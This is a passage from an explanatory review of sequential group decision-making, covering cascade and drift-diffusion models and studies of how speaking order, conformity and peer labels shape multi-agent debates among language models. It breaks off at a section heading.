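Stickler and colleagues don't discuss language models, but their set-up resembles one that developers often build, in which three copies of a model read the same case file and then each runs its own searches. The case file is shared evidence and the search results are partly private, so the first copy to answer has probably relied heavily on the file. Copies that read the same material and reason identically correspond to c = 1, where the first answer is as good as the others. Separately, a wrong belief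 that all the copies learned in training works like a common starting bias, and reading more of the case file may not reveal it.

### Do language models stop this way?

Language models seem to have something like a decision threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the option of declining to answer, and found that they declined when their internal confidence fell below an implicit cut-off. Artificially boosting that confidence made them decline less often, and suppressing it made them decline more. The models also adjusted when the instructions named a different threshold. Two copies of one model could therefore have different thresholds just because their prompts differ.

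*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on 91.6% of trials, the tested model's abstention decisions matched a simple cut-off rule that drops the least confident answers. The best possible cut-off would have raised accuracy on the remaining questions by only 0.05 percentage points.

These experiments test whether a model answers at all, not when it stops gathering evidence. Models' judgements are a worse guide to when they stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters correctly judged whether their search results were useful, but rarely used those judgements to decide when to stop. When the experimenters doubled the number of tool calls allowed, the Qwen models that could see their budget made 61–71% more calls and did no better. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, failed mostly by answering too early. Success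 improved when the surrounding program tallied each model's judgements and used the tally to decide when to stop it. Among agents like these, the first to answer may just be the one with the smallest budget.

When an agent gives its answer is also a poor guide to when it decided, since models often settle on an answer well before they state it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a median gap of 523 tokens (word fragments) between the two, with the preference strengthening gradually, somewhat as a drifting belief would. An agent that settles early and then writes a long justification will therefore seem to the rest of the group to have decided late.

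The prediction that slow deciders lose their biases has the least support. If it held inside a language model, longer reasoning should remove the model's initial bias. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had a model answer questions directly and then again with full written reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often ended on the same wrong answer. Extra steps that only elaborate on a first guess add no new evidence that could correct it.

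Reasoning can even make a bias stronger. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities in two versions of a question, one where the model's own values favoured a high number and one where they favoured a low number. In every model tested, the first estimate in the reasoning was less biased than the final answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the two versions grew from 0.08 in the first estimate to 0.24 in the final answer, on a normalised scale. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, the tendency to prefer an option because of where it appears in a list, in four small models. Asking for reasoning increased this bias in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1) and reversed its direction in the fourth.

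The agents in the theorems lose their initial bias over time because they keep receiving new, independent evidence. A language model that thinks for longer about the same prompt receives no new evidence. A model that uses the time to run tests or read new documents is closer to the agents in the theorems, so its late answers may well deserve more trust. A direct test would time several models on the same questions and compare the accuracy of the first and last answers.

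### Expected accuracy by cause

The figures below come from theorems, simulations and worked examples about idealised agents that don't react to each other, so they aren't error rates for language models.

| Why the agent is first | Compared with other agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone (equal thresholds, no bias, separate evidence) | Equally likely to be right | 88% for first and last |
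| Lower threshold | Less likely | 62%, against 88% for cautious agents |
| Starting bias unrelated to the truth | Depends on the direction of the bias | Near 0% in a large group if the strongest bias is wrong, against 73% for the last agent |
| Noisier handling of evidence | Less likely | 56%, against 73% |
| Better evidence that the agent doesn't know is better | More likely | 92%, against 86% for a random agent |
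| Better evidence, correctly weighed | Equally likely, but sooner | 88%, in a quarter of the time |
| Partly shared evidence | Less likely | 86%, against 90% for the second of two |

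## When does the first decision carry the group, and when does the group recover?

Once agents in the drift-diffusion model can see each other's decisions, a wrong first answer can spread, but the others' reactions to it also give the group new evidence. Karamched and colleagues (2020) worked out what perfectly rational agents would do with that evidence. In their model, every agent sees each decision as soon as it is made, no agent can reverse a decision, and all agents know how the others gather evidence.

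### A wrong first choice, followed by two waves

Suppose 1,000 agents with a threshold of 1 are choosing between A, which is correct, and B. The first agent decides after about 0.036 time units and is right 73% of the time. In this case, it chooses B.

The other agents know that the first one had 1 unit of log-odds in favour of B, so they each move their own belief by 1 towards B. Any agent already leaning towards B, however slightly, crosses its threshold and chooses B as well. An agent that was leaning towards A now leans towards B, but not by enough to commit.

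About half the group follows because the first decision comes so early. By then, an agent's private evidence is mostly noise, and only about 55% of agents lean towards the right answer. The other 45%, or about 446 agents, follow the first one to B. In general, the expected share that follows is

½ (1 ± θ/√(4π ln N)),

with a plus if the first choice is right and a minus if it is wrong. Both shares approach one half as the group grows.

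The undecided agents now see who followed and who didn't. Followers must have been leaning towards B and holdouts towards A. Each agent's lean provides only weak evidence, about θ/√(π ln N), or 0.21 units. But there are about 107 more holdouts than followers, and this surplus provides about 23 units of evidence for A. Even from B's side of the scale, an undecided agent needs at most 2 units to reach the threshold for A, so they all choose A. Multiplying the surplus of holdouts by the evidence from each gives the general formula for this second update, θ²N/(2π ln N).

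The group therefore recovers only in part from a wrong first choice. About 55% of its members end up right, and the 446 who followed are stuck with B. When the first choice is right, everyone ends up right. A majority vote would usually give the right answer in both cases, but a unanimity rule would deadlock the group whenever the first choice was wrong.

Bate and colleagues show that the majority becomes steadily more accurate as the group grows, but the average member's accuracy peaks at a finite group size and then falls towards 87%. In a very large group, the first decision comes almost immediately, so the agents that follow it have hardly any evidence of their own.

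### Groups too small to recover

The second wave depends on group size. With a threshold of 1, the formula gives an average update of 2 units only once the group has about 49 members. This fits the simulations by Bate and colleagues, in which most groups of fewer than 50 had not finished deciding within two waves of a wrong first choice. Most groups of up to about 30 still had undecided members when the waves ended.

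If the holdouts outnumber the followers by only two or three, their evidence weakens the first agent's choice but doesn't outweigh it. The undecided agents then learn nothing further from each other and go back to gathering evidence. A margin of more than about six to eight is usually enough to outweigh the first choice.

Bate and colleagues give an example with three agents, Blue, Green and Pink. Blue chooses the right answer after 0.303 units of time, when Green's belief is +0.016 and Pink's is −0.135. Blue's decision adds 1 to both beliefs. Green's rises to 1.016, which passes the decision threshold of 1, so Green follows. Pink's rises only to 0.865, but Pink can now infer from Green's choice that Green had been leaning the same way as Blue. This adds another 0.361 to Pink's belief, so Pink follows too. If Pink's belief had been below −0.361 when Blue decided, Pink would have stayed undecided.

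The same figures show how much power the first agent has in a group of three. With a lean worth 0.361, each of the other two has a 59% chance of leaning towards the right answer. If the first agent chooses wrongly, at least one of the others will follow about 65% of the time, and because votes are final in this model, the majority will then be wrong. If the first agent chooses correctly, at least one will follow about 83% of the time, making the majority right.

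Even so, members of small groups do better than lone agents. In the simulations, agents are right about 78% of the time in groups of seven to ten, compared with 73% alone. Bate and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people choosing between staying and escaping were right 74% of the time in private and 79% in groups of 3 to 17.

### Hasty and cautious members

Because real groups are rarely uniform, Karamched and colleagues (2020) also consider a group in which a share γ of the agents is hasty, with threshold θmin, and the rest are cautious, with threshold θmax. As before, a hasty agent almost always decides first. Its effect on the others depends on whether they know it was hasty.

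Suppose hasty agents decide once they have 0.3 units of evidence for an answer, and cautious agents once they have 1. The first choice is right only 57% of the time, and it moves every other agent 0.3 units towards the chosen answer. That is enough to make the hasty agents already leaning that way choose it too. A cautious agent would follow only if it already had 0.7 units of evidence for that answer, and a typical lean this early is about 0.08. The first wave therefore consists almost entirely of hasty agents, and the cautious agents can see how they split before deciding.

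The favourable share of hasty agents follows from the formula for the second update. There are γN hasty agents, so their split is worth θmin²γN/(2π ln(γN)) on average. To settle every cautious agent, even one that leaned strongly the wrong way, it has to be worth 2θmax. Setting the two equal gives

γ = 4πθmax ln(γN)/(Nθmin²).

Since γ appears on both sides, Karamched and colleagues replace ln(γN) with ln N:

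γ ≈ 4πθmax ln N/(Nθmin²).

For 15,000 agents with thresholds of 0.3 and 1, the simplified equation gives about 9%, or 1,340 hasty agents. Solving the first equation by trial and error gives about 6%, or 960 agents, so the simplification overstates the number.

| Hasty agents out of 15,000 | Average evidence from their split | Agents that follow a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (1%) | 0.4 | about 70 |
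| 960 (6%) | 2.0 | about 460 |
| 1,340 (9%) | 2.7 | about 650 |
| 13,500 (90%) | 20 | about 6,600 |

With too few hasty agents, the split provides too little evidence. A typical cautious agent needs about 1.3 units to choose A after a wrong first choice, so 0.4 units leaves it undecided and it must keep gathering its own evidence. This slows the group but does little other harm. If there are too many hasty agents, the split is very informative, but nearly half the group has already followed the mistake and can't reverse their choice.

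The formula uses averages, but single runs vary a good deal. With 1,340 hasty agents, the evidence from the split has a standard deviation of about 2.3, almost as large as its mean. After a wrong first choice, the cautious agents would immediately choose correctly in roughly 70% of runs, choose wrongly in about 7%, and remain undecided in the rest. Still, in simulations with 15,000 agents, Karamched and colleagues found that mixed groups were more accurate than uniform groups that made their first decision equally fast.

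The formula also implies that, with these thresholds, a group of fewer than about 960 agents can't supply enough evidence even if every member but one is hasty.

Suppose agents make the earlier mistake of assuming that everyone shares their own threshold. Any cautious agent that leans towards B then follows a hasty agent that chooses B. About half of all 15,000 agents now follow a wrong first choice, rather than half of the 1,340 hasty ones. The second wave still corrects the rest, but the average member is right only about 79% of the time, as if every member were hasty, even though nine in ten are cautious. If everyone were cautious and knew it, the figure would be about 87%.

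People seem to fall between these two cases. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers, 2025), the 84 people in the final sample judged whether clouds of dots contained more red or more blue, first alone and then in pairs, where they saw each other's answers in real time. The partner who had needed less evidence when working alone was more likely to answer first. How much evidence that person needed also affected the pair's accuracy, while how much the more cautious partner needed had no detectable effect.

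However, answering in pairs did not make people less accurate overall. The hastier partners became more cautious than when alone, and the more cautious partners gave less weight to the answers they saw, especially when the two thresholds were far apart. This is roughly what an observer who knows the other's threshold should do. The participants could learn their partner's habits over many rounds, but agents that meet for a single question can't.

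### What silence reveals

In the wave model, agents that don't follow the first decision provide the evidence that corrects it. Silence can also be informative before anyone has decided, if one answer requires more evidence than the other. In their earlier paper on evidence accumulation, Karamched and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses A at a belief of +2 and B at −1. Each observation moves its belief up one step, down one step or not at all. If the agent is still silent, its belief must be 0 or 1, because at −1 it would already have chosen B, so its silence is evidence for A. After a few observations, the value of that evidence levels off at 0.5, which amounts to 62% confidence.

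When evidence arrives in very small steps, the limit is always the midpoint of the two thresholds. For the fraud detector from earlier, which needs log-odds of 0.4 to flag a payment and 4.6 to clear it, a long silence adds about 2.1 to the log-odds that the payment is legitimate. That gives 89% confidence if the initial probability of fraud was 50%. With equal thresholds the midpoint is zero, so silence gives no evidence either way until somebody decides.

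One agent's silence usually provides little evidence unless its thresholds are very unequal, but the evidence adds up when an observer watches several agents that can't see each other. Ten silent agents with thresholds of +2 and −1 together provide 5 units of evidence for A, which gives more than 99% confidence. Karamched and colleagues use the example of a desirable new product that hardly anyone buys. Hesitation across a whole network suggests that something is wrong with the product, even though one person's hesitation means little.

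If two agents watch each other, each can learn from the other's silence several times. Each first sees that the other hasn't chosen B and shifts slightly towards A. If neither then chooses A, each learns that the other's evidence was too weak to reach the threshold even after that shift. This narrows the range of beliefs the other could hold, which may prompt another adjustment. The exchange always ends after a finite number of steps, and both agents then return to their own observations.

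All of this assumes that the observer knows the thresholds and that the silent agent is still working. An automated code reviewer that posts only when it finds a fault is quick to object, so its silence counts in the code's favour. But if it has crashed or is waiting for a slow server, its silence is not evidence about the code, and the other agents may be unable to tell the difference.

### Simultaneous updates and double counting

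The agents considered so far keep careful track of what each decision reveals. Reina and colleagues instead study agents that treat every answer they see as independent evidence, even when it partly reflects their own. They find that these agents can go badly wrong when they all update at the same time, but do much better when their decisions are spread out over time.

In the simultaneous version, 50 agents each get one signal of varying quality and form an opinion with a level of confidence. Each agent communicates only with its neighbours in a random network. In every round, all agents add their neighbours' log-odds to their own. This is correct in the first round, when the opinions are independent. In the second round, an agent hears its own first opinion back from its neighbours and counts it again.

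This can change the answer. In one example, a coordinator is 90% confident in B, and four workers are each 70% confident in A. Each worker communicates only with the coordinator. Pooled correctly, the five agents' evidence favours A by 1.2 units, or 77% confidence. In the table, positive numbers favour A.

| | Coordinator | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2.20 | +0.85 |
| After round 1 | +1.19 | −1.35 |
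| After round 2 | −4.21 | −0.16 |
| After round 3 | −4.84 | −4.37 |

After three rounds, all five agents are about 99% confident in B, the wrong answer. They have counted the coordinator's opinion too often because it reaches every worker and comes back from all of them. B wins only because some agents have more connections than others. If every agent could see every other, each opinion would be repeated equally often, and the agents would become far too confident but still favour the answer supported by the pooled evidence.

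Reina and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each level of variation in the agents' accuracy. They compared this rule with one in which agents average their neighbours' opinions instead of adding them. The averaging rule eventually gives every agent the correctly weighted average. The adding rule reached agreement sooner but was wrong more often.

The staggered version uses 50 of the agents described earlier, which share a threshold but differ in how clear their evidence is. Each announces its decision once, on reaching the threshold, and its neighbours give more weight to a fast decision. Suppose half the agents have a drift of 2 and half a drift of 0.5, with a threshold of 2. An almost immediate decision counts for about 2.5 units, because it probably came from a well-informed agent, while a decision after 4 units of time counts for only about 1.1.

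Reina and colleagues simulated 500 groups in which each agent had ten neighbours on average, and counted a cascade whenever one decision set off at least five others. When evidence quality varied widely, the best-informed agents started the most and largest cascades, but when it varied little, all agents were about equally likely to start one. Most members decided correctly, and did so more often than they would have alone. The agents still treated every decision they saw as independent, but this did less damage because the opinions that spread first were usually right.

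These results don't show that staggering alone makes a group more accurate, because agents in the two versions also receive different kinds of evidence and combine it by different rules. Reina and colleagues say the two versions can't be compared directly. Agents in the staggered version also announce each decision only once, so they can't keep amplifying each other's opinions as agents in the simultaneous version do.

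### Should a fast answer count for more or less?

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about how to treat a fast answer because they assume different reasons for deciding early. In the mixed groups of Karamched and colleagues (2020), all agents get equally good evidence and the early ones decide after seeing less of it, so observers should discount a fast answer. In Reina and colleagues' model, all agents need the same amount of evidence to decide and the early ones get clearer evidence, so observers should give a fast answer extra weight.

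Reina and colleagues criticise the earlier model for ignoring how long a decision took, but this criticism applies only where the quality of evidence varies. If everyone's evidence is equally good and the observer knows the decider's threshold, the time taken gives the observer no information beyond the decision itself.

Using the wrong rule can lead observers to follow an answer backed by little evidence. Suppose observers with a threshold of 2 see an almost immediate answer and give it 2.5 units, the weight it would deserve from a mix of well and poorly informed agents. Every observer will then follow unless it already has more than half a unit of evidence against the answer. But if the answer came from a hasty agent with a threshold of 0.5, it deserves only 0.5 units. The starting biases that Linn and colleagues studied are a third case, in which a fast answer may reflect hardly any evidence.

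Evolution might reduce the problem by making early deciders more careful. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022), individuals evolved to copy the first responders about as strongly as the model allowed. In larger groups, they also evolved to require more evidence before deciding, which makes copying the first responder safer. Developers who set each agent's evidence threshold separately don't get this protection unless they test the group as a whole.

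### Which assumptions language models break

Language models in a debate can usually change their answers, which could help a group recover. In the example with 1,000 agents, the 446 that followed the first choice could see the same split as everyone else, and the split's 23 units of evidence would be more than enough to make them switch. But an answer that an agent can freely withdraw may reflect less evidence, so the others shouldn't automatically count it as a full threshold of evidence.

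The models also require agents to know the statistics of the group, including each other's thresholds and the quality of their evidence. A language model typically sees only another agent's name, answer and some reasoning. Copies of one language model with identical prompts may have similar thresholds, so each could do quite well by assuming that the others are like itself. In a group built from several language models, the same assumption could let the hastiest one lead. The reasoning that agents post might help by showing that an answer rests on a quick guess, but only if it accurately reports the evidence behind the answer.

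It is also unclear whether language models would learn from agents that don't follow the first choice. The second wave starts only if agents notice these holdouts and treat them as evidence against that choice. In the urn experiment described earlier, language models weighed their colleagues' stated diagnoses as evidence, but every colleague had stated one, so the experiment didn't test how the models interpret a refusal to follow.

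Independent evidence is probably the most important assumption, because recovery depends on a small imbalance. In the group of 1,000, only 55% of agents lean towards the right answer, A, when the first decision arrives. Suppose something in their training had instead made all of them start out 52% confident in B, and none of them knew this. Only about 44% would then lean towards A. After a first choice of B, most of the group would follow, and the rest would take that majority as strong evidence and join them. Even after a first choice of A, most would hold out, and they would take each other's reluctance as strong evidence for B. The second wave that lets independent agents recover would then spread the shared mistake.

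## Does speaking first give a language model more influence in a debate?

Language models in a debate can explain their reasons and change their answers, so an early answer doesn't bind any of them. Xu and colleagues tested whether speaking first still gives an agent more influence by running the four-round debates described earlier in both orders, with the strong agent speaking either before or after the two weak ones.

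Each of ten teams paired one of five weaker models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, with one of two stronger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. All ten answered the same 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems).

### Who prevails when the agents disagree

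Xu and colleagues measure influence by comparing the group's final answer with each model's standalone answer, the one it gives when working alone. They keep only the questions on which the strong and weak models' standalone answers differ and the debate ends on one of those two answers, which is about 45% of questions. The strong agent's influence is the share of these debates that end on its standalone answer, and the weak agents' influence is the remaining share. For example, if the strong model alone answers B and the weak model alone answers H, a debate that ends on H counts toward the weak agents' influence, and a debate that ends on D is excluded.

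| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Weak agents' influence | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Group accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The weak agents prevailed twice as often when they spoke first. The strong agent also had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of team and benchmark, though in one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Ability still mattered, because the strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last and was outnumbered two to one. In the three-agent example at the start, by contrast, the group always adopted the first speaker's view.

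Accuracy changed much less than influence. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means the order changed the winner on about 9% of all questions, but the group answered only 2.3% more of them correctly. If nothing else differed between the two orders, then on the questions where the order changed the winner, the strong agent's answer was right only about 25 points more often than the weak agents' answer.

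The group did better in both orders than the strong model alone, which was right 62.3% of the time. The weak models averaged 41.3%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since an agent in a debate answers four times and a model working alone answers once.

The effect of speaking order also depended on the questions. On SuperGPQA, the strong agent's influence fell from 81% when it spoke first to 45% when it spoke last, while on the algebra problems it fell only from 81% to 73%. This could be because an agent can check an algebra answer by redoing the calculation but may have no way to check a claim about a specialist subject. Each additional point of difference between the two models' standalone accuracy also reduced the effect of order on influence by about 0.4 points.

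### Speaking order or majority pressure?

A strong agent that speaks last reads two answers that oppose its own. Those answers probably match each other, because the weak agents are copies of one model and the second has read the first's answer. When the strong agent speaks first, the next agent reads only the strong agent's answer. If it adopts that answer, the last agent faces a majority on the strong agent's side. Changing the order therefore also changes which side can form a majority before the other has spoken.

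Xu and colleagues kept the weak agents next to each other so that the direct link between them stayed the same in both orders. They describe the 21 points as the total effect of changing the order, including its effect on what the agents then write. Putting the strong agent in the middle would help separate the causes, because that agent would read one opposing answer instead of the two it reads in last place. If its influence still fell nearly as far as it does in last place, majority pressure would explain little of the loss.

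In one of their debates, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a question wrong that it answers correctly when working alone. The question is what engineers use to choose the dimensions of a machine key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. The correct answer is the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite go first and answer that it is the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gives the same answer, with a reason for it, and never mentions the shaft's diameter. All three agents keep the wrong answer until the end.

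A debate between two agents has no majority, so any effect of speaking order must come from something else. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave pairs of models 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose from five verdicts, such as "not at fault", and each debate stopped when they agreed or after four rounds. Nearly 90% of the debates ended in the first round when Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first and GPT-4.1 replied, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

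The same two models agreed on 66% of the disputes when neither could see the other's verdict. Reading Claude's verdict therefore made GPT-4.1 more likely to agree, while reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to agree. These figures measure how readily the second speaker agrees. They don't measure who wins the debates that continue. The disputes also have no correct answer, so agreeing isn't necessarily a mistake.

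Sachdeva and van Nuenen then estimated how much one earlier verdict in the same round changes the odds that a model will repeat it. It multiplied the odds by 9.2 for GPT-4.1 and by 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, barely changed them for Claude (1.03), and halved them for DeepSeek-V3.2. Speaking first is therefore an advantage only if later agents tend to conform.

Debates among all three models support the idea that speaking first gives a model more influence. GPT-4.1 usually judges people not at fault. When it spoke first and Claude spoke last, the group reached that verdict in more than 70% of disputes. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

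This matters for the experiment by Xu and colleagues because every strong agent in it was a Gemini Flash model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model in that line, conformed readily in the moral debates. A strong agent that conforms as little as Claude 3.7 Sonnet might lose much less influence by speaking last.

### Making the last speaker more stubborn

If the strong agent loses influence because it gives way too easily, telling it to resist should restore some of that influence. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding personality prompts to debates in which the strong agent always spoke last. For low agreeableness, they told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. For high agreeableness, they told it to accommodate the others and favour compromise. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from debates without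 a personality prompt.

| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more | +12.6 | +0.8 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered nearly half of the influence and about 70% of the accuracy lost when it spoke last. But giving it more influence didn't always make the group more accurate. When the weak agents also became more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose from 68.4% to 71.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. Xu and colleagues think the weak agents sometimes contribute something useful, which the group loses if they defer too much. The difference in accuracy is small, but making only the weak agents more agreeable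 also raised the strong agent's influence without improving accuracy, which fits the same explanation.

These results may reflect instruction-following more than personality, because the low-agreeableness prompt directly asks for the behaviour that the influence measure picks up. Xu and colleagues checked this on one team, GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler prompt that named the trait but prescribed no behaviour. With this prompt, the strong agent's influence was only 4 points higher with low agreeableness than with high. With the full instructions, the gap for the same team was 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA Diamond. When the simpler prompt made the strong agent disagreeable, the group's accuracy was 74.2%, about the same as the 74.4% with no personality prompt.

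Prompts about extraversion mainly changed the length of the agents' justifications. The side given such a prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence, whether the prompt asked for high or low extraversion. One possible reason is that both versions describe how the agent should present a change of answer, which may make a change more likely.

### Speaking order and position in the text

A model that answers late in a debate reads several earlier answers, and their order can also affect how much each one influences it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that answers near the end have more influence, which seems to contradict the first-speaker advantage.

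In their main experiments, ten copies of a model first answered alone. Each copy then read the group's answers in a set order and answered again. When the researchers moved the correct answers to the end, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, rose from 41.2% to 64.0% on logic puzzles. GPT-4o mini gained about 3 points on the same puzzles, and Qwen-Plus, which was already right 94% of the time, gained nothing. (One sentence in the paper credits the opposite arrangement, with correct answers first, but the figures and conclusions all favour putting them last.)

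Nobody can use this arrangement in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead put the most widely shared answer last, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 50.0%.

They also tested whether position helps wrong answers. They collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect responses for each of three questions and added them to the text in different orders. The models' final answers tended to follow whichever responses came last, right or wrong. Twenty opposing responses placed after a block of 40 were enough to produce what the researchers call a 50% change. The quality of the arguments can't easily explain this result, because the responses were the same in every order. Three questions are too few to show how general the effect is.

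Changing the speaking order changes what the agents write, because each agent reads the earlier messages before writing its own, whereas reordering finished answers does not change their content. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction, which shows how the first speaker can gain influence even if models favour recent text.

A preference for recent text should reduce the opener's influence, because the opener's message comes first in the transcript. But in the first round, the second speaker has only the opener's message to read. If the second speaker adopts the opener's answer, the third speaker sees that answer in both messages, including the most recent. A preference for recent text would then help the opener's answer spread.

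### Agents that have already answered alone

GPT-4.1's behavior is the clearest evidence that it matters whether an agent has already given an answer. It conformed the most when it spoke second, but changed its verdict least often when it had first answered alone. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran simultaneous debates on the same disputes, in which both models gave a verdict before reading the other's. GPT-4.1 abandoned its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28% of those debates and Gemini in 41%.

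Their estimates show how both can be true. If GPT-4.1 gave a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving that verdict again are 8.3 times higher. Reading another model's verdict multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 gives the same one by 9.2 if the verdict is from the current round, but by only 1.3 if it is from an earlier round. Suppose GPT-4.1 has no initial preference between two verdicts. If it speaks second and reads one of them, it should repeat that verdict about 90% of the time. If it gave one verdict in the previous round while another model gave the other, it should switch only about 14% of the time.

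More recent models also tend to keep the answers they gave before discussion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Each model first answered alone, and then they replied to each other in turn. Depending on the group, 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones. These agents also spoke in sequence, so taking turns is evidently not enough to make models change their answers.

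These percentages don't measure resistance alone, because many members had no reason to change. When Qian gave no instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. A better measure of resistance would be how often members switched when they initially disagreed.

Probabilities from two of the models show the effect of a peer's objection more clearly. After an objection, the probability that the model would choose the answer it already held rose by 3 points on average for Qwen3.8-27B and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling. Qwen3.8-27B kept its answer but became less sure of its earlier explanation. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of that explanation dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

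However, answering alone first does not always protect an agent from its peers' influence. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran simultaneous debates among three agents, with almost the same instructions for revising answers as Xu and colleagues. Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. In groups of two Llama 3.1 8B agents and one weaker Mistral 7B agent, the majority vote on a general-knowledge test was right 51.8% of the time before the debate and 43.6% after it. Some groups improved, such as one GPT-4o mini agent and two Llama agents, whose accuracy on school mathematics rose from 88.4% to 92.8%.

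Wynn and colleagues used smaller and older models than Qian did, and asked questions that have right answers. Any of these differences could explain why their agents changed their answers more. The moral debates are a fairer comparison because the same models judged the same disputes under both protocols.

This distinction makes the results compatible. The first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues measured can arise in the first round, when later agents have not yet stated an answer. The agents studied by Zhang and colleagues and by Qian all had an answer before they read anyone else's, so no single first speaker could shape the whole discussion. An answer's position in the text can still affect these agents when they revise their own.

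### How another agent's answer takes hold

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Three copies of the same model answered alone, then debated for three rounds. In the control, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without reading each other's.

In this control, Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate when it reconsidered alone, so peer influence may not explain the whole decline that Wynn and colleagues found in groups that used it.

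In one experiment, Batra and colleagues took an agent's earlier response and a disagreeing peer's response and swapped the labels showing who wrote each, without changing the wording. Labelling a response as the agent's own raised the log-odds of its answer by 0.75 to 1.30, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the agent's own response before or after its peers' responses changed the log-odds by at most about 0.03. They moved only one response in a group of three, so this result doesn't rule out the larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found when they reordered ten.

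Attachment to one's own text could explain why the last speaker in a sequential debate does so badly. In the first round, the last speaker has no response of its own to defend. Once it repeats the group's answer, that answer appears under the speaker's own label in every later round. In the machine-key debate, Gemini 2.5 Flash would then have read its own statement in favour of the wrong answer three times. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. A test could remove the labels from a sequential debate and check whether the last speaker returned to its standalone answer more often.

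Agents often change their minds before they write any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Among agents that later changed their answer in the debate, the forced answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% in the control condition. The reasoning that followed therefore often justified a choice the model had already made.

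The answer format may have enlarged the first-speaker advantage. Xu and colleagues asked their agents to state an answer first and then justify it very briefly. Without hidden reasoning beforehand, a model answering this way can't work through the question before it decides whether to follow the first speaker. Longer reasoning might not remove the advantage, though, if the model has already made its choice by the time it starts to write.

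Other agents' reasoning had more effect than their answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, reading only the peers' answers moved the log-odds towards those answers by 0.59, compared with 1.31 for reading only their reasoning. In the cascade model, sharing reasons should help later agents because it reveals what each earlier agent knew. Here, the reasons were also the main influence drawing agents towards an answer, whether or not it was right.

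The models also responded to information about who was speaking. Describing a peer as having a strong record on similar questions, rather than a poor one, raised the log-odds of the peer's answer by 0.56 to 1.9. Describing the peer as a professor, rather than an ordinary member of the public, raised them by 0.01 to 0.79. Xu and colleagues presented the earlier messages only as solutions from other agents, so a strong agent speaking last had no indication that the first speaker was weak.

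When every agent answers alone first, the advantage goes to the majority rather than the first speaker. Of the many groups in Batra and colleagues' study that began split two to one and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's original answer. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right, three agents are worth

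3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 this gives three, and with ρ = 1 it gives one. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had spent the same number of rounds reconsidering alone.

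## Do groups of language models follow early popularity?

Agents in a debate read each other's reasons, but in many other systems an agent sees only a running total, such as the number of earlier agents that recommended a document. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people, to test how language models respond to such totals.

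### The original experiment

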